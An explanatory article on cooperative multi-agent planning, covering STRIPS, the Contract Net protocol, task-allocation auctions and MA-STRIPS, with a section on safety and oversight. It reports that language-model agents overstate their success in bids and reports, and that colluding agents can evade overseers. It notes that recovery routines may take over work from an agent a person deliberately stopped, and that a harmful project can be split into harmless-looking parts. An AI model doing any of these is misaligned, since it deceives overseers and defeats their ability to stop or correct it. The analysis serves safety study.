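# Cooperative multi-agent planning and its relevance to AI safety

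## What cooperative multi-agent planning covers

Cooperative multi-agent planning is a field of artificial intelligence that studies how several agents can find courses of action that together achieve a shared goal. An agent here is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. The usual examples are delivery trucks, mobile robots in a building, sensor networks and disaster-rescue teams. More recently, researchers have built teams of agents on large language models and given them software projects or scientific problems to split up. This use connects the field to AI safety, because several capable agents, each acceptable on its own, can still cause harm as a group if nobody has worked out how their actions fit together.

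### A plan for one robot

Planning means working out, before acting, a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a desired one. Much of the field still uses a notation that Nilsson and Fikes introduced in *STRIPS* (1970), which describes a problem solver for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. A state is a list of the facts that hold at a given moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are lists of facts to delete and facts to add. A goal is a condition that the final state must satisfy.

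Take a robot at place *a*, a box at place *b*, and the goal that the box be at place *c*. The robot has two actions:

- Go from *x* to *y*. Precondition: the robot is at *x*. Effects: delete "robot at *x*", add "robot at *y*".
- Push the box from *x* to *y*. Precondition: the robot and the box are both at *x*. Effects: delete both of those facts, add "robot at *y*" and "box at *y*".

The robot starts at *a* and the box is at *b*, so the robot cannot push it yet. It goes to *b*, then pushes the box from *b* to *c*, which achieves the goal. STRIPS finds such a plan by comparing the current state with the goal, picking an action that would reduce the difference (here, pushing), and treating that action's unmet precondition as a new, smaller goal.

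The description of "go" doesn't mention the box, so the planner needs some other reason to conclude that the box is still at *b* when the robot arrives. An earlier system, by Green, needed an explicit axiom for every kind of fact that an action left unchanged. Nilsson and Fikes replaced all those axioms with the convention that whatever an action's lists omit stays as it was. This convention saves a great deal of search, but it is safe only if nobody else is moving boxes.

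### What a second agent changes

Earlier planners, including STRIPS, were designed for a world that changed only through the planner's own actions. In a short contribution to Davis's *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI* (1980), Kurt Konolige and Nils Nilsson proposed what an agent should have when there are other planners in its world. It should have a representation of what the others believe and can do, actions for informing and asking them, and "spontaneous operators", which represent changes the agent did not itself plan.

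Edmund Durfee's textbook chapter *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning* describes a method, adapted from earlier work by Georgeff, for checking whether two robots' separately made plans are compatible. The method compares robot A's next action with robot B's. If the preconditions and effects of both actions, and the conditions that hold during them, can all be true together, the robots may act at the same time. Otherwise, A can go first if the state it leaves behind satisfies B's preconditions, or vice versa. If neither order works, the actions conflict. For example, if A plans to push a box from *b* to *c* and B plans to push the same box from *b* to *d*, their actions conflict because whichever robot goes first moves the box away from *b*, where the other needs it to be.

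The method then works backwards through the plans to find which earlier situations are unsafe. Starting two actions together is unsafe if *either* of the situations that could follow is unsafe, since the robots may finish in any order. Once both actions have ended, the situation is unsafe only if *both* continuations are, because a coordinator can still choose who starts next. The method then inserts waiting steps to avoid the unsafe situations, so that one robot pauses until another releases it. The number of possible interleavings grows exponentially with the length of the plans, but the method remains usable because it can drop any action that doesn't interfere with another. It therefore works best where coupling, the degree to which the agents' plans depend on one another, is low.

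Despite this extra trouble, using several agents is sometimes unavoidable, as when the trucks belong to different firms or no single sensor can cover the area. In other cases the reason is speed, and Durfee uses the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to show the best case. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. If each move offers *b* choices and the solution takes *n* moves, there are *b*ⁿ sequences for a blind search to consider. Five disks need 31 moves, which at three choices a move means about 600 trillion sequences. But the puzzle can be divided at the move of the largest disk, and each part can be divided again, so with enough agents working in parallel the solving time grows only with the logarithm of *n*. To get this speedup, every part must be solvable independently, there must be at least as many agents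 as smallest parts, and handing out work and collecting results must add almost no overhead. Durfee concedes that few problems are like this.

### The phases, and three jobs within them

*Introduction to Planning in Multiagent Systems* (de Weerdt and Clement, 2009) divides the process into phases. Goals are first allocated to agents, who form plans by refining the goals into subtasks and scheduling them. The agents then communicate their choices to find and resolve conflicts before executing their plans. Real systems mix these phases or skip some of them, and they differ most in when they coordinate.

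Coordination can happen before planning, through a convention such as driving on the right. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if all agents use the same one. Agents can also coordinate during planning by exchanging pieces of unfinished plans, or after planning, as in Durfee's method for merging finished plans. Or they can wait until execution, as when two robots meet in a corridor and have to work out how to pass. Early coordination takes little effort but tends to produce less efficient plans. Durfee describes two delivery robots whose routes may clash at a door. Their designer can permanently assign each robot its own door, which requires very little search or messaging. Alternatively, the robots can work out the timing around the shared door in detail, which requires more of both but may produce shorter routes.

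Cooperative multi-agent planning involves task allocation, arbitration and goal sharing. *Task allocation* means deciding which agent does which part of the work. *Arbitration* means settling conflicts between agents' plans or claims over things like space, resources or order, such as when two agents need the same door or box. *Goal sharing* means that agents hold a goal in common, with commitments about what each does when the goal is reached or becomes impossible. Two agents can have identical goals without these commitments. If one then discovers that the goal is out of reach and stops without telling the other, the other may carry on for hours, waiting for help that will not come.

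*Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning* (Torreño, Onaindia and colleagues, 2017) defines the task as one in which agents that are "not self-interested" build a joint plan for a common goal. This excludes companies in a supply chain that each pursue their own profit, whose dealings are mostly studied in game theory. The field has assumed cooperation since it began. Davis's report contrasts "benevolent" problem solving among willing systems with arrangements that force a compromise on systems with incompatible aims, and places distributed AI firmly in the first category. Durfee separates coherence (the agents want to work together) from competence (they know how), and assumes a fair degree of coherence from the start, because designers built the agents that way or because the rewards come only through joint effort.

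This is a large assumption, and for trained agents it needs evidence that a designer of hand-written planners never had to supply. Even when it holds, cooperative agents can get poor results, and most of the literature is about this problem.

### Who plans, and where the computing happens

"Multi-agent planning" can mean planning *for* many agents, where one planner works out everybody's actions, or planning *by* many agents, where each agent plans its own part from what it knows. Torreño and colleagues distinguish this from whether computation is centralised in a single process on one machine or distributed across separate programs that exchange messages. A system with several planning agents can use either kind of computation, though people often conflate the two distinctions. The planner MAPR nominally has several planning agents, but one central process solves their tasks in a fixed order.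 FMAP also has several planning agents, but it gives each its own program and can run them on different machines.

A single planner with a full view can check every pair of actions, but it needs access to all the information, including any that the agents' owners may want to keep private. When both planning and acting are spread across agents, Durfee notes that the complete plan need not exist anywhere in the system. This is efficient, but it leaves a supervisor with no single document to inspect.

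### From sensor networks to language-model teams

The field began as "distributed AI", and its first problem was getting processors to work together over radio. Lesser and Corkill, in a history of their laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, recall that in 1976 Robert Kahn of DARPA, the US defence research agency, suggested linking cheap microprocessors by packet radio to interpret sensor data. Bandwidth was limited, so the processors had to exchange conclusions instead of raw data. In June 1980, 22 people met for what Davis called the first workshop on distributed AI, though a December 1978 workshop on sensor networks could also reasonably be considered the first.

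Corkill's Distributed NOAH (1979) was one of the first planners in this line of work. It gave two agents one block-stacking goal each and let either agent ask the other to wait before an action that would spoil its own plan. It needed many messages and worked poorly when some were lost. Partial Global Planning, which the Amherst group developed on a simulated vehicle-tracking network, was more robust. Each agent sent parts of its plan to others, which merged them into an incomplete picture of the whole, looked for duplicated work and proposed improvements during execution. During the 1990s the group generalised the method beyond vehicle tracking, and later work applied it to scheduling hospital patients. In the same decade, the STEAM system let agents detect and recover from broken commitments. *A Survey of Research in Distributed, Continual Planning* (1999), by desJardins, Durfee and colleagues,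 described planning and execution as one continuous activity that computational agents and human planners might share.

Most of that research was about coordinating agents that already had their own planners. According to Torreño and colleagues, researchers in the 1990s paid little attention to how agents could form a collective plan in the first place. Brafman and Domshlak extended the STRIPS notation to several agents in 2008. Torreño and colleagues credit the renewed interest to a 2015 competition for multi-agent planners, which promoted the extended notation.

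Meanwhile, other researchers worked on settings where actions have uncertain results and agents see only part of the world. A fixed sequence of steps is not much use in these settings, so the solution is a *policy*, a rule for choosing an agent's actions based on what it has observed. A joint policy is one such rule per agent. With an accurate model of the world, a program can in principle calculate a good policy. Reinforcement learning is for cases without such a model. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. To train the box-pushing robot this way, a designer would give it a point whenever the box arrived at *c*, instead of listing the effects of its actions. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once, often from one shared reward, so each agent's surroundings keep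 changing as the others learn. Wang, Gong and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), list sample efficiency, stability, interpretability and generalisation among the method's remaining weaknesses.

The newest teams consist of language-model agents. Developers train a large language model on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to follow instructions. To turn it into an agent, they wrap it in a program that supplies a task, a record of what has happened so far and a list of tools, such as a web search or a way to run code. The model writes out which tool to use, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the record, and this repeats. In a team, each agent also has a role and can send messages. Wang and colleagues cite two systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, in which the designers use the agents' instructions to assign roles such as product manager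 and programmer. Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent that splits the task, hands out the parts and combines the results. All the phases of older planning systems are still recognisable, but the agents now carry them out in ordinary language.

Learned policies lack the explicit descriptions of actions that earlier planning methods relied on. Durfee's method for finding conflicts, for example, takes each action's preconditions and effects as input. A language-model agent can write out a plan for its teammates to read, which is an advantage over most learned policies, but nothing forces its later actions to match the plan.

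### Safety-relevant coordination

Much of the coordination literature is about waste. *Scaling Up Agent Coordination Strategies*, for instance, lists unintentionally wasted effort, squandered resources and missed objectives as results of poor coordination. Safety-relevant coordination is narrower. It means that a group avoids destructive interference, keeps to its constraints when the work is split, and stays correctable by people.

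Destructive interference, where one agent's action ruins another's work or makes it dangerous, is the contested category with higher stakes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents that share a goal have no conflicting aims, so interference between them falls under miscoordination.

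Constraints are harder to keep, because each agent can stay within a limit that the group exceeds. If three purchasing agents share a 100-dollar limit but each checks only its own orders, each can spend 90 dollars without noticing that the total is 270. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a taxonomy of collective risks by Bisconti and colleagues that allows for this kind of result, in which correlated failures arise even though every agent complies locally. A designer can divide the limit in advance, giving each agent 33 dollars, but then an agent that needs 40 dollars is stuck even if the others spend nothing. Planning researchers similarly add constraints to each agent's task so that the agents can plan separately, and this method has the same drawback.

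Correctability means that people can see what the group is doing and can stop or redirect all of it. The planning literature offers less support for this condition than for the other two, and mostly treats people as fellow planners or sources of advice. Wang and colleagues do describe human participation at critical stages and human corrections to plans, but mainly as ways to get a better result. Collusion, in Hammond and colleagues' sense, directly threatens correctability because agents that coordinate covertly can get around the people or programs overseeing them. Even without collusion, a recovery routine like STEAM's can threaten correctability, because it is meant to let a team meet its goal after a member fails. Unless the designers mark the difference, a member that a person has deliberately switched off looks to its teammates like one that has broken down, and they may take over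 its work.

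## The Contract Net protocol: allocating tasks by bids

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes the connection problem, which is how to match computers that have tasks to hand out with idle computers in the same network. In Smith's protocol, the computers, or agents, negotiate with each other. This avoids sending every request through a central scheduler whose failure would stop the whole network. An agent with a task to hand out becomes the *manager* of that task and invites bids, and an agent that wins the work becomes a *contractor*. These roles apply only to that task, so an agent can manage one contract while it works on another. A contractor can also split its task and subcontract the parts, becoming the manager of those subtasks.

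### From announcement to report

Smith tried the protocol on a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some agents in the network have plenty of computing power but no sensors. Others have sensors but can do little with the data. One of the first jobs is to decide which sensors will send signals to which processor:

1. A processor announces the task. Its message gives a short description of the task and the processor's own position, the conditions a bidder must meet (it must have a sensor and be in area A), the information a bid must contain, and a deadline.
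2. Each eligible sensor agent ranks the announcements it has heard by its distance from the sender. Just before the nearest manager's deadline, it sends that manager a bid with its position and the name and type of each of its sensors.
3. The manager picks a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors. The award message tells each winner which of its sensors to use.
4. The contractor sends interim reports if partial results are useful, and a final report when it has finished. The manager can also end the contract early with a termination message. The contractor then stops work and ends all its outstanding subcontracts.

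The sensors and managers choose each other, the sensors by how close a manager is and the managers by how spread out the sensors are. The bid in this example is a description and contains no price. Smith doubted that a single number could generally capture how important a task is, or that all agents would agree on it.

Much of the paper covers cases where the simple sequence fails. If nobody answers an announcement, the manager can't tell whether the other agents are busy, have ranked other tasks higher or can't do the task. It can therefore demand an immediate reply of "busy", "ineligible" or "low ranking", and then either wait or loosen its conditions. When the whole network is busy, task announcements only add traffic, so idle agents announce their availability instead. A manager that has already chosen an agent can skip the bidding and send it a directed contract, which the agent may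 refuse with a reason. A language-model team whose orchestrator assigns the work is closer to using directed contracts than the full protocol.

Bids are binding, and an agent may have several outstanding, so it can win more contracts than it expected. It then works through them in the order they arrived, even if an urgent one arrived last. Smith accepted this because letting agents refuse awards would have required at least one more message per transaction.

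Termination passes down the explicit links from managers to contractors and their subcontractors, so a person who controls the top manager can stop everything below it, as long as every contractor obeys. But the same links let a manager detect that a contractor has failed, announce the task again and award it to another contractor. Like STEAM's recovery routine, this process can replace a contractor that a person has switched off on purpose.

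### Which allocation problems are hard

Smith designed the protocol to find a suitable contractor quickly and did not analyse how far the resulting allocation might fall short of the best one. Gerkey and Matarić (2004) supplied that kind of analysis for robot teams in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*. They assume that every robot can estimate its utility for every task. Utility is the expected quality of the robot's work minus the expected cost, or zero if the robot can't do the task or the cost would exceed the quality. The aim is to maximise the team's total utility.

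How hard this is depends on whether a robot can do several tasks at once, whether a task can need several robots, and whether the team assigns only the work in front of it or also plans a schedule. Combining these gives eight classes of problem:

| Robots and tasks | Assign once, now | Plan a schedule |
|---|---|---|
| One task per robot at a time, one robot per task | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
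| One task per robot at a time, some tasks need several robots | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Some robots do several tasks at once, one robot per task | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Some robots do several tasks at once, some tasks need several robots | NP-hard | NP-hard |

"Polynomial time" means computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In the one easy class, the Hungarian method, an algorithm from 1955, finds the best assignment of *n* tasks to *m* robots in time proportional to *mn*². Gerkey and Matarić ran it on a 700 MHz Pentium III, and it solved problems with 300 robots and 300 tasks in under a second. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Good approximations exist for some of the NP-hard classes, but in 2004 Gerkey and Matarić knew of none for the last one in the table.

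Even an ordinary problem like Smith's traffic network falls outside the easy class, because the manager needs a *set* of sensors and the value of each depends on which others it has. Splitting robots into groups like this is a set-partitioning problem, which airlines also face when they schedule crews.

All eight classes also assume that the tasks are independent. None of them covers problems where one task must finish before another starts, or where a robot's utility for one task depends on what the other robots are doing. Gerkey and Matarić give the example of transport robots choosing between roads, where each robot's best choice depends on the congestion the others cause. They warn that leaving such effects out of the utility estimates can be "detrimental, if not catastrophic". *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* was a later attempt to classify problems with interrelated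 utilities and constraints. Smith had acknowledged the same limit and recommended the protocol for problems that divide into fairly independent subtasks.

### Why the highest bid can be the wrong one

Even in the easy class, designers often use a simpler greedy algorithm instead of the Hungarian method. It awards the highest bid first, removes that agent and task, and repeats. Suppose agent A values task 1 at 10 and task 2 at 9, while agent B values task 1 at 9 and task 2 at 1, and each can do only one task. A's bid of 10 wins task 1, which leaves B with task 2, for a total of 11. The reverse assignment would have yielded 18.

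The greedy total is always at least half the best possible total. Each award rules out at most two pairings from the best assignment, the one with the same agent and the one with the same task. Neither can be worth more than the award, because the greedy rule always takes the highest available bid. Raising both 9s in the example to nearly 10 and lowering the 1 to zero brings it close to this limit, with a greedy total of 10 and a best total of almost 20.

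An auction can reach the best assignment if it uses prices and each agent picks the task with the largest value minus price. When both prices are zero, A and B both want task 1. If the price of task 1 rises to 2, A prefers task 2 (9 against 8) and B still prefers task 1 (7 against 1), so they no longer compete and the total value is 18. However, finding the right prices can take many rounds. For teams of fewer than about 200 robots, Gerkey and Matarić think it is probably better for the robots to broadcast all their estimates and run a central algorithm on them.

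The guarantee is weaker when tasks arrive one at a time and the team can't reassign a robot that is already working. In that case, giving each new task to the best free robot achieves at least a third of what a planner that knew every task in advance would achieve, and no other rule can guarantee more without a forecast of future tasks.

Gerkey and Matarić also compared six published robot systems. Nearly all of them used the greedy rule or something close to it, though their designers described them in different terms and justified some by analogy with free markets. The rule may well do much better in practice than its worst case, but Gerkey and Matarić had only anecdotal evidence for this.

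### Bidding without an auctioneer

The greedy rule as described needs someone to collect the bids and announce the winner. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, removed that role for fleets of autonomous vehicles that can communicate only with their neighbours. In the simpler of their two algorithms, each vehicle can take one task. It claims the task it values most, then swaps lists with its neighbours showing the highest bid each knows of for every task. In the example above, A and B would both claim task 1. After the exchange, B would see that A's bid of 10 beats its own 9, give up the claim and take task 2. The total is again 11.

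The consensus-based bundle algorithm extends this to vehicles that can take several tasks each. It alternates between two phases:

- In the first phase, each vehicle builds an ordered bundle of tasks. It adds the task that would increase its total score the most, records that increase as its bid, and repeats until the bundle is full or nothing more is worth adding.
- In the second phase, neighbours compare their lists of highest bids and winners, using time stamps to discard old news. A vehicle that finds it has been outbid on a task drops that task *and every task it added afterwards*, because it worked out those later bids on the assumption that it would be doing the earlier task. It then goes back to the first phase.

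The process ends when the vehicles' lists stop changing. Choi and colleagues proved that it does end, that no task is assigned to two vehicles, and that the total value is at least half the best possible. The proof of the last guarantee requires two main conditions, in addition to a network that eventually carries every bid to every vehicle.

One condition is that a task must never become more valuable to a vehicle because of what is already in its bundle. Suppose two parcels are going to the same distant village, each is worth 10, and the drive subtracts 8 from a vehicle's score. The first parcel adds only 2 to the score, but the second adds 10 because the vehicle is already going there. This violates the condition, and a rival that bids 3 for one of the parcels can break up a trip worth 12. Many software tasks also violate it, since an agent that has already read a module can fix a second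 bug in it with less work.

The other condition is that the vehicles score tasks using the same accurate information about the situation. If their information differs, the algorithm still produces an assignment without conflicts, which is what Choi and colleagues mean when they call it robust. But the assignment may be poor, because the vehicles can agree on who bid highest even when that bid is incorrect.

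### When a bidder misjudges itself

Suppose A would produce 10 on task 1 and 4 on task 2, while B would produce 2 and 5. The best total is 15, with A on task 1 and B on task 2. But suppose B overrates itself and bids 12 for task 1, while all other bids are accurate. The greedy rule then gives task 1 to B and leaves task 2 to A, so the real total is 2 + 4 = 6.

A better algorithm such as the Hungarian method would make the same mistake, because according to the bids this assignment is worth 12 + 4 = 16 and the right one only 15. The result is 40 per cent of the best actual total, which is below the greedy rule's guaranteed minimum of half. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which compares an assignment with the best one *according to the bids*. Gerkey and Matarić likewise define "optimal" relative to the information available in the system, including its noise.

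Overconfidence doesn't change the assignment if every agent overestimates by the same factor. If A and B both bid double their true values, the bids would be 20 and 8 for A and 4 and 10 for B, and each would still get the right task. Unequal errors can cause wrong assignments, and an auction is especially exposed to them because it selects high bids, which are more likely than others to be overestimates. Economists have designed auctions in which bidders gain nothing by lying, but these don't correct B's error, because B believes its bid is accurate.

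The sensors in Smith's network hardly faced this problem, because their bids listed hardware and the designer could store that list in each agent. A language-model agent that bids to fix a bug has to predict whether it will succeed, so how well the auction works depends on how accurately the agent can judge its own abilities.

The evidence on that knowledge is mostly discouraging. Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked a range of models to predict whether they would succeed at given tasks, and all were overconfident. Most still did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would pass from those they would fail. A manager with records of past work can therefore use an agent's predictions by correcting for consistent exaggeration. But each model needs its own correction, and a newer model may not need a smaller one. Newer and larger models were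 not generally better at distinguishing tasks they would pass from those they would fail, although Claude models did show such a trend.

One of Barkan's tests resembles a bidding decision. The models had to choose whether to take on a task when failure carried a penalty, and could learn from earlier attempts. Their choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they took on work they should have declined. After seeing their own failures, some models, but not all, lowered their estimates and chose much better. On tasks with many steps, several of the leading models became more overconfident as they went along, so a contractor that behaved this way would send reassuring interim reports while its work was going wrong.

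Final reports have the same weakness. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) covers agents that estimated their chance of success after finishing the work. In the worst case, a Gemini agent put its success rate at 77 per cent when it was actually 22. If an agent this overconfident bid its expected value for a task worth 10, it would offer 7.7 and deliver 2.2 on average, and would beat an accurate rival that offered 6. Adversarial prompting, which asks the agent to look for faults in the work, reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

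Both studies tested models older than the best ones of late 2026, so the exact figures are probably out of date. But Barkan's finding about newer and larger models is a reason not to assume that the problem will go away as models improve. For now, a manager should estimate a language-model agent's chance of success from results that someone other than the agent has checked, rather than trust the agent's bid. Robotics has a precedent in Parker's L-ALLIANCE, whose robots learned their utility estimates from experience.

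### Authority and liability: a proposal

The Contract Net protocol determines who does a task, but not what the contractor may access or change while doing it, or who is responsible for any damage. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind address these questions in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They keep the bidding, and imagine market hubs where people and agents advertise tasks and compete for them. But they define delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work, and propose many safeguards for it.

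The safeguard most relevant to overconfident bidders is "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent may hand over a task only if someone can check the outcome precisely, for example with automated tests or a formal proof. If the outcome is too vague or would take too many resources to check, the agent has to split the task further until the pieces can be checked. The contractor then doesn't have the final say on whether it succeeded, but the task can still go to the wrong bidder, and the team still loses the time. The method also assumes that if each piece is acceptable, the whole is too. This assumption fails when a limit applies to the total, as with the three purchasing agents who each stayed under 100 dollars. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that someone could exploit this deliberately by splitting a harmful project into parts that each look harmless.

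They propose that an agent pass on only the access that a subtask needs. An agent with full access to a database might let its subcontractor read only certain rows. In high-stakes fields, this access would last only as long as the task, and a person might have to approve it.

Suppose A hires B and B hires C. A has no contract with C, so A holds B responsible for everything, and B seeks redress from C. B also checks C's work and passes a signed statement of the result up to A. In a long chain, the person at the top can't realistically inspect the agent at the bottom, so Tomašev and colleagues add "liability firebreaks". At these points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person for renewed authority.

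They are also more cautious than Smith about replacing a contractor that fails. The system may automatically hand a failed step to another agent if the step is reversible, such as drafting an email, but it must stop or call a person if the step is irreversible and important. This would not fully solve the problem of a contractor that someone has deliberately switched off, since a manager could still replace it for reversible work.

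Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments with the framework, and some of it depends on institutions that don't exist yet. An agent has to care about its reputation or have money at stake before the threat of losing either can influence it. In their design, an agent posts a deposit before starting work and carries a record of past contracts from job to job. They note that an agent could improve its record by accepting only easy tasks.

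### Budgets: a partly tested idea

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, doubt that penalties can work on language-model agents, because a system typically creates an agent for one task and then discards it. They propose halting an agent that breaks its contract and holding the orchestrator accountable for how it divided the resources. Their opening example is from late 2025, when two agents in a research team kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that such runaway spending reflects a gap in how computer scientists think about programs, which have resource limits imposed from outside but no means of assessing whether the goal is worth the cost.

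A contract in Ye and Tan's sense specifies the inputs, the required output, the tools the agent may use, its resource budget, its time limit, what counts as success, and what ends the contract early. The budget can cover several resources, such as tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), web searches and money. When an orchestrator delegates to workers, their combined budgets must not exceed its own, a rule Ye and Tan call a conservation law.

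Their scheme is also less rigid than dividing a shared limit in advance, as the three purchasing agents might have done. It holds back a reserve, typically 10 to 15 per cent, and returns whatever a finished agent didn't use to a common pool:

available budget = reserve + the sum of (allocated − spent) over all finished agents

If the three purchasing agents share 100 dollars and keep 10 in a reserve pool, each starts with 30. If one finishes after spending 5, its unspent 25 goes back to the pool, which rises to 35, and an agent that needs 40 can draw the extra 10 from it. Total spending still can't exceed 100 dollars, as long as the system can stop each agent at its limit.

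That proviso doesn't quite hold for language models. The system can count a call's tokens only after the call ends, so it can block later calls but can't stop the one that exceeds the budget. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, for example, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system halted it.

That trial was part of the team experiment, in which a researcher, an analyst and a report writer worked in sequence on 50 topics. The orchestrator never handed out more than its total budget, but this is a modest result because a program can guarantee it by adding up three numbers before the work starts. Report quality varied much less with contracts than without them. This finding is more informative, although much of the difference came from a single disastrous run in the group without contracts.

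The headline result comes from a different experiment, in which one agent wrote code and another tested it, over 70 programming problems. With a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of revision, and running updates on their usage. Without one, they had no token limit and up to six rounds. The contract cut average use by 90 per cent, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0 to 52.9 per cent, which Ye and Tan report as not statistically significant. But with only 70 problems, the test could easily have missed a real loss of that size.

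The token budget probably did not contribute to the savings either. The variance that Ye and Tan report for the runs with contracts is too small for any of those runs to have reached 50,000 tokens. The savings must therefore have come from the lower limit on rounds, the running updates, or both. A plain cap on the number of rounds, which the common agent frameworks already offer, might have achieved much of the same savings.

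Ye and Tan describe workers that hire their own workers and agents that negotiate their budgets, but they tested neither. The agents in their experiments had fixed roles and did not bid for work. The results therefore support limiting a contractor's budget, but they do not show whether an auction among language-model agents would pick the right contractor.

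## Companies that plan deliveries together without sharing their data

Bidding works once someone has split the work into jobs. Often the agents have to work out the split as they plan, and they may belong to owners who don't want to show one another how they operate. Torreño and colleagues illustrate this with two transport agencies and a factory that needs a package of raw materials. The package is in the area that Agency 1 serves, and the factory is in the area that Agency 2 serves. The only place that both agencies' trucks can reach is a storage facility where the areas meet. The agencies have to cooperate on this delivery, but they may compete for other business, so neither wants to reveal its roads or its truck's position.

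### Public and private facts

In 2008, Brafman and Domshlak, in *From One to Many*, introduced MA-STRIPS, a notation for such problems that recent work such as *Collective Counterfactual Planning* (2026) still cites as a starting point. It keeps the states, preconditions and effects of STRIPS and adds only that every action belongs to an agent. An MA-STRIPS problem consists of:

- a set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the package is at the storage facility";
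- a set of actions for each agent;
- the facts that hold at the start;
- the facts that must hold at the end, which are the common goal.

Here, each agency can drive its truck and load or unload the package, and the factory can make the product once the package is there. The goal is to make the product.

A fact is private to an agent if it doesn't appear in the preconditions or effects of any other agent's actions. The position of truck 1 is private to Agency 1, and so is the fact that the package is in truck 1. "The package is at the storage facility" is public because both agencies can load and unload there. "The package is at the factory" is public because Agency 2 makes it true and the factory depends on it. By this definition, the finished product would be private to the factory. However, *Privacy Preserving Multi-Agent Planning with Provable Guarantees* (Beimel and Brafman, 2018) follows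 the usual practice of making all goals public, so that every agent can tell when the team has finished.

An action is private if it mentions only private facts. Suppose truck 1 starts at L1, the package is at L2, truck 2 starts at L4, and direct roads connect the places each truck has to visit. A full joint plan is then:

| Step | Agent | Action | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agency 1 | Drive truck 1 from L1 to L2 | Private |
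| 2 | Agency 1 | Load the package at L2 | Private |
| 3 | Agency 1 | Drive truck 1 to the storage facility | Private |
| 4 | Agency 1 | Unload the package at the storage facility | **Public** |
| 5 | Agency 2 | Drive truck 2 from L4 to the storage facility | Private |
| 6 | Agency 2 | Load the package at the storage facility | **Public** |
| 7 | Agency 2 | Drive truck 2 to the factory | Private |
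| 8 | Agency 2 | Unload the package at the factory | **Public** |
| 9 | Factory | Make the product | **Public** |

The agents only have to agree on the four public actions and their order. Agency 2 needs to know that the package will be at the storage facility before step 6, but not how it gets there.

### Why coupling matters more than the number of agents

One way to solve an MA-STRIPS problem is to pool everyone's actions and run an ordinary planner. In the worst case, the cost of doing so can grow exponentially with the length of the whole plan. Brafman and Domshlak's algorithm searches over the public actions first. Each agent proposes up to δ public actions and a time slot for each, and the algorithm checks two things:

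- Some agent must supply every public fact that a proposed action needs, and no agent may destroy that fact before the action takes place.
- Each agent must be able to fill the gaps between its own public actions with private ones.

If no combination of proposals passes both checks, the algorithm raises δ by one and tries again. In the example, δ = 1 fails because Agency 2 has to load and unload. With δ = 2, the agents find the plan above. The slots fix only the order of the public actions, so any number of private actions can fit between them.

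Up to a constant factor, the worst-case cost is at most

*f*(*I*) · *k* · *N*^(δ+1) + *k* · *N*^((δ+1)(ω+1)), where *N* = *k* · δ · *a*

Here *k* is the number of agents and *a* is the largest number of public actions available to any of them. *I* is the computation needed to solve the hardest planning problem that a single agent faces alone, and *f*(*I*) is the computation needed when the agent must also include its promised actions in its plan. δ is the smallest limit on public actions per agent that still allows a solution.

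The last parameter, ω, depends on which agents can affect each other. Two agents are linked if a public action of one can supply or destroy something the other needs, or if both can do this to a third agent. ω is the tree-width of the resulting network. It is 1 for any network without loops and grows with the number of agents if they are all linked to one another. In the example, the network is a chain from Agency 1 to Agency 2 to the factory, so ω = 1.

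The exponents contain δ and ω but not *k*. With δ = 2 and ω = 1, they are 3 and 6, so doubling the number of agents multiplies the second term by 2⁷ = 128. That factor is large, but it is the same at every doubling, whereas an exponential term would roughly square each time. If the factory needed two packages, Agency 2 would have to load and unload twice, which would make δ = 4 and raise the exponents to 5 and 10.

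Suppose Agency 1's area gains a thousand junctions and its truck has to pass fifty of them on the way to the storage facility. This adds many driving steps to the plan, all of them private. The plan still has one hand-over between the agencies and four public actions, and δ and ω are unchanged. Only Agency 1's route planning becomes harder, and Agency 1 can do that planning without consulting anyone.

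Brafman and Domshlak also found a way to lower ω. Each agent names the supplier it expects to provide each fact, and when, so suppliers only have to check requests addressed to them. Suppose twenty suppliers can each deliver the same part to a factory but don't otherwise interact. The original method links all of them to each other, which gives ω = 20. With named suppliers, the network is a star and ω = 1.

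New agents can still raise δ or ω, for instance if each new agent has to deal with all the others. And if one agent's private problem is nearly as large as the whole problem, planning for that agent alone may be too hard. Brafman and Domshlak think it is probably better in that case to treat the team as a single system. Planning First, the first planner built on MA-STRIPS, scaled badly when there were many public actions, which is consistent with the bound.

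A shared limit can also undo the benefit of private roads. If the two trucks draw on one fuel allowance, every drive uses fuel the other agency needs, so every drive becomes public. δ rises to 4, and each extra stretch of road can raise it further. Dividing the fuel in advance would make the drives private again, but one agency could then run out while the other had some left.

### Coordinating before, after or during planning

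MAPR coordinates the agents before they plan by giving each goal to an agent that can achieve it alone. The agents then plan in turn, each extending the previous one's plan. This is efficient when every goal has such an agent, but in the delivery example no agent can get the product made by itself, so MAPR fails. Even when one agency could make the whole delivery, MAPR can miss a better plan that includes a hand-over.

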